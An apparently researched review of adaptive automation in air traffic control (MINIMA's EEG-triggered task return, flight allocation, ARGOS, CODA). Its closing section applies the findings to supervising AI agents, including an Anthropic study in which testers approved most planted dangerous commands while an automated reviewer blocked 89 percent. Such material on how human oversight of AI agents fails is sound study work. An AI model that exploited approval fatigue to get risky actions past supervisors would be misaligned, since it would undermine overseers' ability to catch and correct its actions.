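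After training, each controller did two 45-minute sessions in random order. In the fixed session, the automation stayed at its high level. In the adaptive session, the system checked the controller's recent vigilance scores every five minutes. It switched to a low level of automation if the scores had been mostly low, and back to the high level if they had been mostly high. The switches did not require the controller's approval.

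Accounts of the trial give different numbers of participants. In *Evaluation Results*, the project's own report on the trial, Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues (2018) say that 15 controllers took part but include only 13 in the analysis. One had to drop out after software crashes disrupted training, and another, a last-minute substitute, skipped the training and did not have time to finish. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's short public summary, *Keeping an eagle eye on automation*, gives 15, apparently counting everyone who took part. Di Flumeri and colleagues give 14 without explaining why.

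### What changed at the low level

The low level changed much more than who did a single task.

| Feature | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting aircraft | Computer does it | Controller does it |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at recently | No signal | Highlighted |
| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Computer resolves it | Highlighted for the controller to resolve |
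| Aircraft off its planned path, or too close to another | Computer corrects it | Highlighted for the controller to correct |
| Aircraft off its schedule | Computer corrects it | Highlighted for the controller to correct |
| Display of the time between landings | Hidden | Visible |
| System messages | Need no response | Need a response |
| Sector | Normal size | Larger |
| Questions about the traffic | None | Appear on the screen |

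Much of this is attention guidance, which directs the controller's eyes to an aircraft that may need attention. An eye tracker recorded where the controller was looking. The system highlighted an aircraft if the controller had not looked at it during its last 1.5 nautical miles of flight. At 180 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in 30 seconds.

It is harder to tell how much work controllers got back. Di Flumeri and colleagues list speed and altitude clearances as manual at both levels, but also say the arrival manager sends them automatically. Controllers clearly got back accepting aircraft, which takes only a moment, and resolving conflicts, which were rare. The trial is therefore weak evidence about returning clearances, which seemed the best task to return first.

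*MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research website, describes the project as combining returned tasks, attention guidance and new tasks intended to raise vigilance. Because the low automation level introduced all of these together, the trial cannot show which made a difference. If the on-screen questions alone kept controllers alert, the computer could have kept doing all the work with the same benefit.

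### How the vigilance score worked

The system recorded EEG through 15 electrodes and used one of them only to remove the effects of blinking. It then measured theta, alpha and beta waves over the front and back of the head.

The frequencies of these waves vary between people, so the researchers first recorded each controller for a minute with eyes closed, when alpha waves are easiest to see. They found the frequency at which the alpha waves were strongest and used it to set the limits of each band. For someone whose alpha waves peaked at 10 cycles a second, theta would run from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to 12 and beta from 12 to 26.

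The controller then supervised traffic for 15 minutes under high automation, so that the system could learn what high and low vigilance looked like in that person's EEG. To raise vigilance at the start, the researchers asked two questions. After three minutes they asked how many aircraft the controller had under control, and after five they asked how high the lowest approaching aircraft was. They had told the controller to expect two questions at any time, so after the second the controller knew that no more would come.

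The researchers labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance." A program then looked for the EEG measurements that best separated the two periods and gave each one a weight. It combined them in a linear formula:

**Vigilance score = (weight 1 × measurement 1) + (weight 2 × measurement 2) + … + constant**

The program set the weights and the constant so that the score would be close to 1 in the first five minutes and close to 0 in the last five. Suppose the only useful measurement was the strength of alpha waves at the back of the head, which averaged 4 units in the first period and 9 in the last. A weight of −0.2 and a constant of 1.8 would turn 4 into 1 and 9 into 0. If the controller's alpha strength was 6 units later in the day, the score would be 0.6.

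During the main sessions, the system calculated the score from overlapping two-second pieces of EEG and averaged it over 30 seconds. It used the controller's own threshold to classify vigilance as high or low. The system checked vigilance only every five minutes, which limited the adaptive session to eight switches, so the automation could not switch back and forth as quickly as it might with some other EEG triggers.

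The researchers did not measure vigilance during the calibration, but assumed that it was high at the start and low at the end. This is reasonable, since people often become less vigilant during a monotonous watch. But over 15 minutes the controller also gets used to the display, becomes more comfortable or bored, and stops answering questions. This weakens the method, because the program could have used any of these other changes to separate the two periods.

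The researchers had planned to calibrate the system with two short scenarios, one designed to keep vigilance high and the other to keep it low. Berberian and colleagues report that these scenarios did not reliably separate the two states in a pilot test with five controllers. The 15-minute version worked better. With weights learned from it, the system could distinguish the first five minutes of another session from the last five with 82 percent accuracy on average, though this test too measured only whether it could tell early from late.

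It was also unclear what the EEG changes in the pilot meant. Over time, theta waves seemed to weaken and beta waves at the front of the head seemed to strengthen. The MINIMA researchers interpreted both changes as signs of falling vigilance, but the engagement index that NASA researchers developed in the 1990s would count both as signs of greater engagement. The pilot had only five participants, too few to show which interpretation was right. The MINIMA score did not need a general rule for interpreting theta or beta because its weights were fitted separately to each controller, but this also makes it harder to check what the score was measuring.

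### Higher scores in the adaptive session

Controllers had higher vigilance scores in the adaptive session and spent less time classified as having low vigilance.

| Result | Fixed session | Adaptive session |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from the first five minutes to the last five | 49.9% | 21.4% |
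| Average self-rated workload, out of 100 | 38 | 43 |

The paper gives the shares of time spent in low vigilance as "0.60%" and "0.39%," but these must be proportions, meaning 60% and 39%. In a 45-minute session, that is about 27 minutes with fixed automation and 18 with adaptive automation.

The differences in average score and time at low vigilance were statistically significant. The evidence for the higher average score looks much stronger in the paper, where the p-value is 0.0023, than in the evaluation report, where it is 0.042. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the sessions had the same effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The two analyses used different statistical tests and different numbers of controllers. The researchers did not test whether the smaller fall over the session was significant.

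Software crashes may have made the adaptive session look slightly better. Two adaptive sessions have only 31 and 37 minutes of usable data, while the same controllers' fixed sessions have the full 45. Since scores tended to fall over time, the missing minutes would probably have lowered the adaptive average. The crashes affected only two controllers, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

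### Where the controllers looked

The eye tracker provided evidence that did not depend on EEG. In the adaptive session, controllers looked at new aircraft significantly sooner after they appeared. According to the evaluation report, the average delays, apparently in seconds, were:

| Session | When the vigilance score was low | When the vigilance score was high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 390 | 354 |
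| Adaptive | 378 | 249 |

Di Flumeri and colleagues instead give delays of four or five seconds. Their figures match the evaluation report's results for controllers' eye fixations per second, so they are probably a copying error. Delays of four to six minutes seem long for professional controllers, but the aircraft appeared outside the controllers' airspace and may not have needed attention at first.

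The earlier looks do not show that the controllers were more vigilant. At the low level, they had to accept aircraft themselves, which gave them a reason to look at each one. The system also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at. These features could make even an inattentive controller look at new aircraft sooner.

The result for fixation rate adds little to the case for adaptive automation. Controllers made slightly fewer fixations per second in the adaptive session, so each fixation lasted longer on average, and the researchers interpreted this as more careful attention. But the average fixation lasted only about a quarter of a second, and the database recorded start and end times only in whole seconds. In both high-score and low-score periods, the median number of fixations per second was slightly higher in the adaptive session.

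### What the controllers reported

Controllers rated their workload slightly higher in the adaptive session, but the difference was far from significant. The researchers had hoped for an increase, because they wanted controllers to be more involved. The ratings do not support their conclusion that controllers found the adaptive session less frustrating and found it easier to perform well. Average frustration was almost the same in both sessions, at 9.1 and 9.0 on a scale from 0 to 33. On the performance scale, where a higher number means less satisfaction, the average rose from 7.9 to 9.1, although the median fell.

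In the questionnaire on mind wandering, controllers rated how often they had thought about things such as family, personal worries or events earlier that day, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). The average was 2.0 with fixed automation and 1.6 with adaptive automation. Thoughts about the traffic and the automation were equally common in both sessions. None of these differences was significant either. Fewer unrelated thoughts would fit the idea that the low level kept controllers involved, but a larger study would need to confirm this.

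### Other reasons the score may have risen

The score may have risen partly because the low level, like the start of the calibration, included questions about the traffic. The researchers had asked controllers such questions during the first five minutes of the calibration, and the program learned to score that period as high vigilance. If the program had learned to recognise the effects of answering questions, the score would rise whenever new questions appeared, whether or not the controller was watching the traffic more closely.

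Using the mouse may also have affected the score. Hand movements generally weaken alpha waves near the top of the head, and the original score used two electrodes in this area to measure alpha waves. In the pilot, weaker alpha waves went with the period labelled high vigilance, so clicking more often at the low level could have raised the score. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, reanalysed the EEG recordings without electrodes near this area, including those two, to avoid mistaking hand movements for vigilance.

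Sebastiani and colleagues could have tested this in their re-analysis by comparing the two sessions without those electrodes. But they report only that their new score fell significantly during both sessions, not whether it was higher on average in the adaptive one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the mouse contributed.

These problems matter more because, as in the Toulouse experiment, the researchers used the same score to switch the automation and to judge whether the switch had worked. Suppose the score mostly reflected how often a controller used the mouse. It would fall after a few quiet minutes, and the system would return tasks that required the mouse. The score would then rise, and the researchers would record an improvement in vigilance.

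The higher score may still reflect a real improvement in vigilance. Having more to do could plausibly make a controller more alert, and the results on mind wandering, though not significant, are consistent with this. The trial shows more directly that controllers' brain activity during the adaptive session stayed closer to what it had been at the start of the calibration.

### No test of the timing

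The researchers compared adaptive automation only with automation that never changed, so the trial does not show that the system needed to measure vigilance, even if vigilance did improve. Controllers might have done just as well if the system had returned tasks at random or on a fixed schedule. In the 1996 laboratory experiment, people who took a task back on a schedule improved about as much as those who took it back because they were missing failures.

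Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledged that they should have included a session with randomly timed changes, though they expected these to help less because they would not come when the controller needed them. To test this fairly, researchers could pair controllers and use the switching times from one controller's adaptive session for the other. Both would get the same amount of manual work, but only the first controller's vigilance would determine its timing. If their results were similar, the system could return tasks on a timer instead of using electrodes to measure vigilance.

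The researchers could also have kept the automation at the low level for a whole session. If controllers stayed as vigilant as in the adaptive session, a permanently lower level might be enough, and they would have no changes of control to keep track of. If their vigilance still declined, the change itself might help keep them alert.

The published results do not show whether any benefit lasted after the computer took the work back. The researchers separated some results by whether vigilance was high or low, but not by the level of automation, so the average for the adaptive session combines minutes when controllers had extra work with minutes when they were only watching. The case for returning tasks depends on how controllers perform while they are only watching, because that is when they have to notice that the automation has failed.

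### Conflicts, awareness and a complaint

Di Flumeri and colleagues wrote that they could not measure controllers' performance because controllers had nothing to do under full automation. But the evaluation report by Berberian and colleagues does include a performance measure. They calculated the share of each session in which no two arriving aircraft in the controller's area were too close, meaning less than three nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

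| Session | When the vigilance score was low | When the vigilance score was high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 89% | 97% |
| Adaptive | 91% | 82% |

Controllers did worse overall in the adaptive session, though the result was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050). They did worst when the system classified their vigilance as high, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The researchers advised treating this result with great caution and thought it should probably be left out altogether. Some controllers had the impression that aircraft were ignoring their speed and altitude instructions. The researchers checked the flight data and found that the system had carried out every instruction, but the aircraft were already descending continuously, so an instruction to descend may have made little visible difference. Controllers who thought their instructions had no effect may have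 stopped giving them.

The low automation level could also have made performance look worse. Controllers had a larger sector, so more aircraft could come too close to each other, and they had to resolve conflicts that the computer would otherwise have handled. The high-vigilance periods probably included many minutes at the low level, because the automation stayed low until the next five-minute check even if the vigilance score rose immediately. The poor result may therefore be due to giving work back to controllers rather than to a loss of vigilance. According to the CORDIS summary, returning tasks can reduce the system's overall performance.

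The researchers had good reason to distrust the only available measure of performance, but someone who read only the 2019 paper would not know that this measure favoured fixed automation. The controllers' complaint is also useful for designing task return, because it suggests that giving controllers instructions to issue may not make them feel involved if they cannot see the aircraft respond.

The trial did not test situation awareness either. The on-screen questions resembled those in the SAGAT method but were meant to keep controllers engaged, and the researchers did not report how many answers were right. The SESAR summary lists better situational awareness, safety and performance among the project's benefits, but the published results do not support any of these.

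It is hard to measure how well controllers notice problems when problems are rare. Berberian and colleagues explained that adding more conflicts would have given them better data but made the automation seem less reliable, and people are most likely to fall out of the loop when automation is highly reliable. Researchers could instead give each controller a single failure near the end of the session and test many more people. They would need roughly 40 controllers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 30 to 60 percent in the share who notice the failure, which is about the size of the gain in the 1996 experiment.

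### Low involvement in heavy traffic

The MINIMA controllers had little to do because the computer was doing most of the work, even though traffic was heavy, at about 90 arrivals and departures an hour. The researchers chose heavy traffic because they expected future automation to let busy airports handle more aircraft. The trial therefore tested whether returning work helps controllers who are uninvolved while automation handles heavy traffic.

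The same low level might have much less effect in light traffic. With 60 arrivals an hour, a controller would accept about five aircraft between vigilance checks, but with six an hour there might be none to accept for ten minutes. Highlighting would be less useful with only a few aircraft on the screen, and a larger sector might add no traffic. Only the on-screen questions could appear as often as before.

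Returning tasks is also riskier in heavy traffic than in light traffic, because a controller who has been watching passively may suddenly have to resolve a conflict among many aircraft. MINIMA used only the controller's brain activity to decide when to switch, so it could return tasks just before a conflict or a rush of arrivals.

### Measuring vigilance with fewer electrodes

Controllers are unlikely to wear 15 gel electrodes for a whole shift. Sebastiani and colleagues tested whether two would be enough. They began in the laboratory with 13 students, who pressed a key as soon as a red circle appeared on a screen. The students' reactions slowed over ten minutes. The researchers built a vigilance score from the EEG of the first and ninth minutes, much as the MINIMA researchers had done with the beginning and end of their calibration.

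Unlike the original trial, this experiment directly compared an EEG vigilance score with how quickly people responded. When a student's score fell, their reactions tended to slow, but the correlation was only −0.24, so changes in the score accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in reaction time within each student. A relationship this weak may be useful for studying groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a particular controller needs more work.

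Sebastiani and colleagues then used the MINIMA recordings from ten controllers. The system was 4 to 17 percent less accurate at telling high from low vigilance with two electrodes than with larger sets. The differences were not statistically significant, but a real loss of accuracy could easily go undetected with only ten people. The researchers also warned that a two-electrode system might be more likely to confuse vigilance with other mental states, such as workload.

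## Other ways to keep controllers involved when traffic is light

No air traffic service appears to use a system that returns tasks to controllers when traffic is light. MINIMA went no further than a simulator, and the newer European projects discussed here began as prototypes or research plans. Control centres routinely keep controllers busy as traffic falls by giving them more airspace. Engineers are also working on computers that handle some flights completely, and on assistants that adjust their help to both the traffic and the controller's state. These approaches would leave controllers with very different work when traffic is light.

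### Combining sectors as traffic falls

When traffic falls, the supervisor of a control centre can merge two neighbouring sectors. One controller takes over all the aircraft and both radio frequencies, and the other takes a break or moves to another position. If each sector had five aircraft, the remaining controller now has ten. When traffic rises, the supervisor reopens the second sector and another controller takes over part of the airspace.

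Centres merge sectors mainly to make good use of their staff, but merging also counters underload. The controller does the ordinary job and the computer's share of it stays the same, so merging adds no doubt about who is doing which task. Unlike giving controllers extra work, it also lets somebody rest, which helps with tiredness on a night shift.

A centre can merge sectors only so far. The controller must be qualified for both sectors, and a larger area means a smaller scale on the screen. Unless the centre links the frequencies, pilots on one cannot hear pilots on the other and may talk over them. Traffic may still be light after the supervisor has merged every sector that can sensibly go together. Splitting a sector again takes a second controller, who has to be nearby and needs a briefing just as the first controller is getting busier, so a supervisor who waits too long causes the overload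 that the split was meant to prevent.

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, which killed 71 people, shows the risk of having one controller work two positions on a quiet night. A controller in Zurich was doing this while his colleague rested, a practice the centre had tolerated because night traffic was light. Neither position had a heavy workload, but both needed his attention at the same time. He was guiding a delayed airliner into a local airport from one position and noticed too late that two aircraft on the other were converging. Maintenance had also disabled the main telephone lines and part of the conflict warning system.

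Combining sectors also helps only if controllers do most of the work by hand. If the computer finds the conflicts and sends the clearances, doubling the number of aircraft gives the controller twice as much to monitor but little more to do. The MINIMA trial enlarged the sector only alongside its other changes, so we can't tell from its results whether the extra airspace helped. There is no good evidence here that controllers notice automation failures sooner in a merged sector.

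### Giving whole flights to the computer

Task return divides the work on each aircraft between the controller and the computer. Researchers at Delft University of Technology propose dividing the aircraft instead, so that the computer handles some flights entirely and the controller handles the rest. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues present this as an alternative to automating more and more functions, which leaves controllers supervising and may weaken their skills and their grasp of the traffic.

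De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) write in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that dividing work by task makes the controller and the computer act one after the other. For example, the computer finds a conflict, the controller picks a solution and the computer sends it, so each has to wait for the other. If each handles different flights, they can work at the same time.

The Delft researchers had tried the idea in an earlier experiment with six professional controllers (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021, *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control*). The computer suggested whether it or the controller should handle each flight. The controllers mostly ignored its suggestions because they wanted more automation than it proposed. They typically gave a flight a direct, conflict-free path and then handed it to the computer. They kept the flights that had to change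 altitude or follow an unusual route.

De Rooij and colleagues called the experiment exploratory, and six controllers are too few to represent the profession. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that controllers will keep enough work for themselves if they have the choice. These controllers trusted the automation and gave it most of the traffic, which on a quiet night could leave them with no traffic to handle.

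The 2024 study compared several ways of making the initial allocation, and de Rooij and colleagues report that almost all the controllers departed from it. The researchers attribute this partly to the automation's limited abilities and feedback, and suggest that allocation should stay flexible or take account of how flights affect one another. The controllers' comments, which de Rooij, Tisza and Borst also report, show that they valued flexibility. Four praised a scheme that started with every flight under manual control, because it let them decide what to delegate. Three rejected allocation by sector because they thought it should depend on the situation, but two saw some use for it when one sector was busy.

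A computer that allocates flights must distinguish simple ones from difficult ones. In *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023) investigated what makes an individual flight "basic" or "non-basic" to a controller. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes software that sorts flights mainly by how many interactions with other traffic it predicts, then assigns simple flights to the computer and complex ones to the controller.

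Having software handle the simple flights and send the difficult ones to the controller is a sensible way to relieve a busy controller, but it would work against task return in light traffic. When a sector goes from 20 aircraft to five, a drop of 75 percent, the number of pairs that might interact falls from 190 to 10, a drop of about 95 percent. Software with a fixed cut-off would therefore count nearly every flight as simple and give the controller almost nothing. As traffic built up again, it would start sending difficult flights to someone who had been idle.

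A designer could avoid this by guaranteeing the controller a minimum share of the flights. In a quiet hour with eight aircraft, the controller might keep three, preferably ones whose paths came close enough to need some thought. With this task return by flight, the controller would practice the whole job, from searching for conflicts to issuing clearances, while the computer kept all its functions for the other five. When traffic rose, the controller could hand one or two simple flights to the computer and keep the rest.

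The drawback is that the controller might know those three aircraft well and the other five hardly at all, as earlier research on the recall of "hot" and "cold" aircraft suggests. If the computer mishandled one of its flights, the controller's practice with the others would help only if it also kept them scanning the whole screen. The system would also need a firm rule for who acts when one of the controller's flights conflicts with one of the computer's, or both might turn their aircraft, or neither. The main findings from the Delft experiments concern trust and delegation, so they don't show whether sharing traffic by flight improves awareness or the detection of failures.

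### Automating the quiet hours first at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation, runs the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. According to the dissertation *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, the centre is developing a shared airspace in which the computer would fully handle routine flights and the controller would keep the complex ones.

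ARGOS ("ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System") is the automation programme at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre. Early slides from the centre trace it to the idea of a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning. The first goal was full automation of basic traffic in ideal conditions. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* also gives night traffic as an example of when the system might carry out its own solutions. Automation at Maastricht would therefore start with simple flights and quiet periods, which is the reverse of returning tasks to controllers when traffic is light.

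In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, describes two routes to full automation, borrowed from the debate about self-driving cars. In the first, the computer gradually takes over more functions everywhere, which inevitably leads through a stage where it makes most decisions and people monitor it. In the second, engineers introduce full automation early in a restricted setting and then widen the setting. Maastricht chose the second route to skip the monitoring stage.

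Hendrickx and the supporters of task return start from the same problem, that people are poorly suited to watching a computer do their job. He wants to remove the need for watching, while they expect it to continue and try to make people better at it.

Skipping the monitoring stage requires a computer that can work unsupervised, at least with simple traffic. ARGOS tries to send each flight straight to its exit point from the sector, climb it as early as possible and bring it down as late as possible, but only if the path is free of conflicts. The required gap between aircraft grows with the length of the forecast because longer forecasts are less certain.

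| How far ahead | Gap in the early version | Gap in Hendrickx's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| 1 minute | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 | 8 |

Larger gaps between aircraft make the automation more cautious, but they also make more flights fail the test for a simple solution. This is a minor drawback in light traffic, when there is plenty of room, which is one technical reason to begin at night. The design also includes checks that a human monitor might otherwise make. For instance, after sending an altitude to the cockpit as a digital message, the system can compare it with the altitude the crew has selected.

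Hendrickx says controllers would also benefit, with less boring, routine work, more time to train in the simulator, and the chance to concentrate on complex traffic. He also lists "less stress but more traffic," so the centre expects to use some of the freed capacity to handle more flights. When traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers found working at their positions boring, and the slides mention high-intensity training as a way to keep them competent.

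Simulator training is an alternative to returning tasks as a way to maintain controllers' skills. An instructor can fit several conflicts and an engine failure into half an hour, and mistakes harm nobody. A controller who gets live clearances back at two in the morning may practise little more than routine descents. But simulator training doesn't keep controllers aware of current traffic, so it can't serve the other intended purpose of task return, which is to keep them ready to take over immediately.

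Under ARGOS, a controller's work in a quiet hour would depend on how complete the automation is. At the final stage, the system would supervise itself with the help of a few engineers, and controllers could train or rest until traffic picked up. They would then start work fresh after a briefing, which may well be better than taking over after two hours of watching. But if regulators or managers still wanted a controller to watch the automated traffic at night, when staying alert is hardest, that person would have even less to do than now, and the centre would have created the monitoring job it was trying to avoid.

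The plan would also change who is liable for mistakes. Hendrickx expects liability to move from operators to organisations and manufacturers, and its basis to move from negligence to product defects. That shift fits a system that nobody monitors, but it would be harder to defend if a controller had a formal duty to watch the system and step in.

ARGOS was a prototype when Hendrickx presented it, and he gave no measurements of how well controllers noticed its faults or followed the traffic it was handling. Such measurements matter a great deal until somebody has shown that the automation can manage simple traffic alone, after which its failure rate matters more.

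### CODA's offer of help

CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) is a European research project that began in 2023. Its assistant would respond to the controller's mental state, as MINIMA did, and also to current and predicted traffic. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant would decide when to help.

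The assistant has three modes. In Manual, the controller does the work and the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, the assistant suggests taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto. The tasks are routine, such as assigning a standard arrival route or preparing a handoff. The controller is always responsible for finding and resolving conflicts, and so still has serious work to do even in Proactive-Strong.

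To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). It does this for the present and for the next few minutes, then takes a weighted average of the two:

**Score = (weight for now × present rating) + (weight for the forecast × predicted rating)**

The highest of the three scores determines the mode. Separate start and end thresholds and a minimum time prevent rapid switching. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and Proactive-Light starts at 2.5 and ends at 1.5.

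| Situation | Traffic | Task load | Need for support | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic is building up | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | Offers help |
| Traffic is dying down | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Goes back to Manual |
| Quiet night, drowsy controller | 1 | 1 | 3 | Offers help |

In the second row, CODA withdraws its help because demand has fallen. This is adaptive aiding. The controller therefore does the whole job in an ordinary quiet hour. As traffic rises, CODA offers to take over some of the routine tasks a few minutes before the peak.

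The third row describes the opposite of task return. The rating for mental state combines workload and stress with fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness, so a high value can mean either overload or underload. With this formula, the system would offer to take tasks away from a drowsy controller in an empty sector.

Veyrié and colleagues may not intend this. They write elsewhere in the paper that a poor mental state can be a reason for more automation when traffic or task load is also high, but the formula leaves out that condition. Adding it would keep the drowsy controller in Manual, which is safer but does nothing about the drowsiness. More practically, a controller in the project's workshops suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue.

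Eight experienced controllers who teach at France's civil aviation school took part in the workshops. They wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, and thought five seconds was far too short for a veto. They also warned that controllers should use the assistant in moderation to keep their skills. The workshops shaped the design but did not measure whether it improved awareness or performance.

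### CODA's test with four controllers

The project's final simulation, in Madrid in March 2025, tested a rather different strategy from the one in the 2026 paper. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that technical limits led the researchers to offer the AI whole flights instead of separate tasks. This made the test closer to the Delft idea of dividing traffic by flight. The software was to use a simplified rule to make each offer between two and five minutes before the aircraft entered the sector. Another controller, at a second console, was to play the part of the AI.

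In *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, Bonelli (2025) reports results from four controllers who worked through three scenarios, with steadily rising traffic, gradually falling traffic and two sudden peaks. He reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, which he attributes partly to the controllers' unfamiliarity with the system and partly to the need to monitor the flights they had given away.

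The second explanation matters for any scheme that divides traffic by flight. A controller who still feels responsible for the computer's aircraft will keep monitoring them, which Maastricht wants to avoid.

The improvements are hard to judge. Bonelli's slides don't show how large they were or include statistical tests, and four people are too few to rule out chance or a general liking for the new tool. The project assessed situation awareness with questionnaires, which may show how aware controllers felt but not what they knew. The results don't include a test of whether controllers noticed an AI failure. An announcement from CODA also lists workload among the improvements, although Bonelli found no significant change in workload.

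The software's forecasts of vigilance were also weak. Bonelli reports that its predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, while its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended to stay the same. He considers the live EEG measurements reliable. If they are, a system that returned tasks could react to a fall in vigilance, but it could not yet reliably predict one.

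The scenario with falling traffic comes closest to the conditions for task return, but Bonelli does not report its results separately. The scenario was designed to show how controllers recover after a busy spell, not how they cope with a long quiet one. The same set-up could test task return fairly directly. As traffic fell, the software could offer the controller some of the AI's flights, and the person playing the AI could later make a deliberate mistake with one of the flights the AI kept. The researchers could then compare how quickly controllers noticed the mistake with and without the extra flights.

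## What the findings offer people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction. A coding agent, for instance, can plan a software change, edit the files, run commands and test the result. The supervisor sets the task, answers the agent's requests for permission and checks the finished work. Like a controller whose computer sends the clearances, the supervisor has to catch occasional mistakes in work they no longer do themselves.

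The closest match to supervising AI agents in human factors research is one person supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle mostly runs itself but sometimes stops for a decision, and the supervisor has to keep track of them all.

### One person and several vehicles

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had 16 young adults run five-minute simulated scouting missions with a drone and a ground vehicle. Participants identified the targets that the drone found, decided what the ground vehicle should do when it stopped, and answered radio calls. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which showed how well they were following the wider situation.

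In some missions, participants had no help. In others, the computer took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon changes. The first two rows below cover the second half of the mission, and the last row covers all of it.

| Result | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
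| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were significantly better than none on all three measures. Adaptive help also beat fixed help on icon changes and workload, though not significantly on awareness. The awareness questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. People without help scored 30 percent, which suggests that they often failed to answer, and the measure may partly reflect how much time they had.

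The advantage of adaptive over fixed help is puzzling because participants had almost the same treatment in both conditions. They noticed so few icon changes that the adaptive help came on in 60 of 64 missions, at the same point as the fixed help. The researchers attribute the advantage to the system's sensitivity to each person, but it had little chance to respond to individual differences when it helped nearly everybody. The gap was statistically significant, but with only 16 people, chance may have contributed to it.

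All of this was adaptive aiding. The missions were busy, and once the automation turned on it stayed on, so it never returned a task to anyone.

In *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system*, Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018) suggested that a robot could help a person when their workload was high and return full control when the workload fell, to keep the person in the loop. Their experiment did not test the return of control, because the help never stopped once it had started.

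Sixty-two students watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. Some of the time they also looked for threats in a robot's video feed. Sensors measured their brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. After three high workload readings in a row, the system began to help by beeping at each icon change. Students who had not triggered the beeps within ten minutes got them anyway for the last five minutes.

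When students had both tasks, the 15 who triggered the help went from correctly identifying 39 percent of icon changes to 56 percent. The other 47 went from 44 to 52 percent. Teo and colleagues concluded that help works better when it responds to a person's state. However, the students' own workload readings determined their group, and those who triggered the help had more room to improve because they started lower. Students also found fewer threats in the video once the beeps began.

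The result for easy work is more relevant to quiet periods. Ten students triggered the help while they had only the map to watch, and their average number of false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6, while the other students' average fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The researchers thought the beeps had made the ten respond too hastily. A trigger based on body signals can evidently start help during easy work, and that help can make performance worse.

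*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in a fighter simulator. An AI offered to take over altitude and heading, and the person flying could accept or refuse. Mission performance averaged 89 percent with these offers, 81 percent with an ordinary autopilot and 64 percent with neither. Participants also rated themselves more alert with the AI. But they flew the same mission each time and in a fixed order, with the AI last in each round, so practice may explain part of the gain. This test, too, gave people help under pressure and did not return work to anyone who had too little to do.

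### Approving without checking

The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before it ran commands or changed files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures that fit this description. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. Neither figure proves much alone, because most commands are probably harmless and a user may reject a good plan after changing their mind. A better test is to plant a mistake and see whether the user catches it.

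Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for such a test. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

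Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second program reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so a tester and the program together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published while making auto mode the default. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. The decline over a session could partly reflect which testers remained, since those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved fastest. But developers working on their own code could catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still miss more than half.

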